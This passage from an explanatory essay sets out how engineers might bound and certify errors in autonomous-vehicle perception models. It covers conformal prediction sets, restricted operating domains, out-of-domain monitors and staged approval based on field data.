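4. For a new image, the model returns every answer whose score does not exceed the threshold.

The set then contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. This holds for any network, provided that the new image and the n examples are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source in no particular order. Images from a new city can break this condition. The National Academies stress that engineers have to calibrate such methods to the conditions the system meets in use.

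The guarantee is also an average over all images. With α = 1%, the sets can be wrong in 1,000 of 100,000 frames, and those could be the 1,000 frames in Group B's neighbourhood. Engineers can prevent this by calculating a separate threshold for that neighbourhood. They need a rule that assigns frames to it, but the rule can use the embedding and doesn't have to mean anything to a person.

Very low error rates still require too many examples to be practical. The position in step 3 can't be larger than n, so n must be at least (1 − α)/α. For α = 1%, 99 examples are enough. For α = 10⁻⁹, engineers need about a billion. With fewer, the only safe set is the one that contains every possible answer.

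A set of labels doesn't help when the detector draws no box around a car. Related methods can set the detector's confidence threshold to keep its average miss rate below a chosen limit. They do this by accepting more low-confidence boxes, which reduces availability, and they depend on similar assumptions.

Formal verification would provide a stronger guarantee, because it proves that a network behaves correctly for every input in a defined set. The National Academies judge that current methods are orders of magnitude behind modern perception models. Most proofs also concern small changes to pixels, whereas a change in the weather is much harder to define mathematically.

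### Restricted domains

A narrower operating domain can reduce the risk from undescribed failures as well as described ones. A shuttle that drives one two-kilometre route at 15 km/h passes the same buildings and junctions every day, so its engineers can test it on a much larger share of what it will encounter. A collision at low speed also usually does less harm. The engineers don't have to know which failures they have avoided. But the route will change over time, and the conditions the model can handle may not match the written limits of the domain, as Ryan and McDermid warn.

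A restriction also works only if the system detects when it leaves its domain. The National Academies point out that such a monitor may itself rely on machine learning and make errors. Suppose the car has to recognise "night, low contrast" from its camera images and fails to do so in 5% of such frames. About 500 of the 10,000 dark frames then get through, with about 45 misses among them. Limits based on a map or a clock avoid these errors, though the time of day doesn't determine whether a street is well lit.

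### Evidence from use

Data from real operation contain the conditions that the system meets, in their actual proportions. The National Academies consider it essential that engineers continuously detect new situations, collect data on them and retrain the model. They give the example of medical imaging, where a model trained at a university hospital often does worse at a hospital with different patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas.

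EASA appears to be moving towards a similar approach. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, said an AI system for detecting other aircraft might be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service.

Field data can support moderately strict claims. Ten thousand cars that each drive for an hour a day accumulate 3.65 million hours in a year. A year without a serious accident would put the accident rate below about one in 1.2 million hours, as long as the software stays the same. If engineers update it every month, each version has about a twelfth of the evidence.

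Missed detections are harder to count than serious accidents. A car the detector missed leaves no trace unless another sensor, a near collision or a person reveals it. Tracking can help because the system often detects in later frames a car that it missed at a distance. Engineers can then count the earlier misses, but this method doesn't count cars that the system never detects.

The people on the road also bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. A certifier can limit that risk by first approving a small fleet at low speeds on familiar routes, and extending the approval only as the measured results justify it. The certifier can base these stages on hours driven and the harm a failure could do, without waiting for someone to explain Group B.
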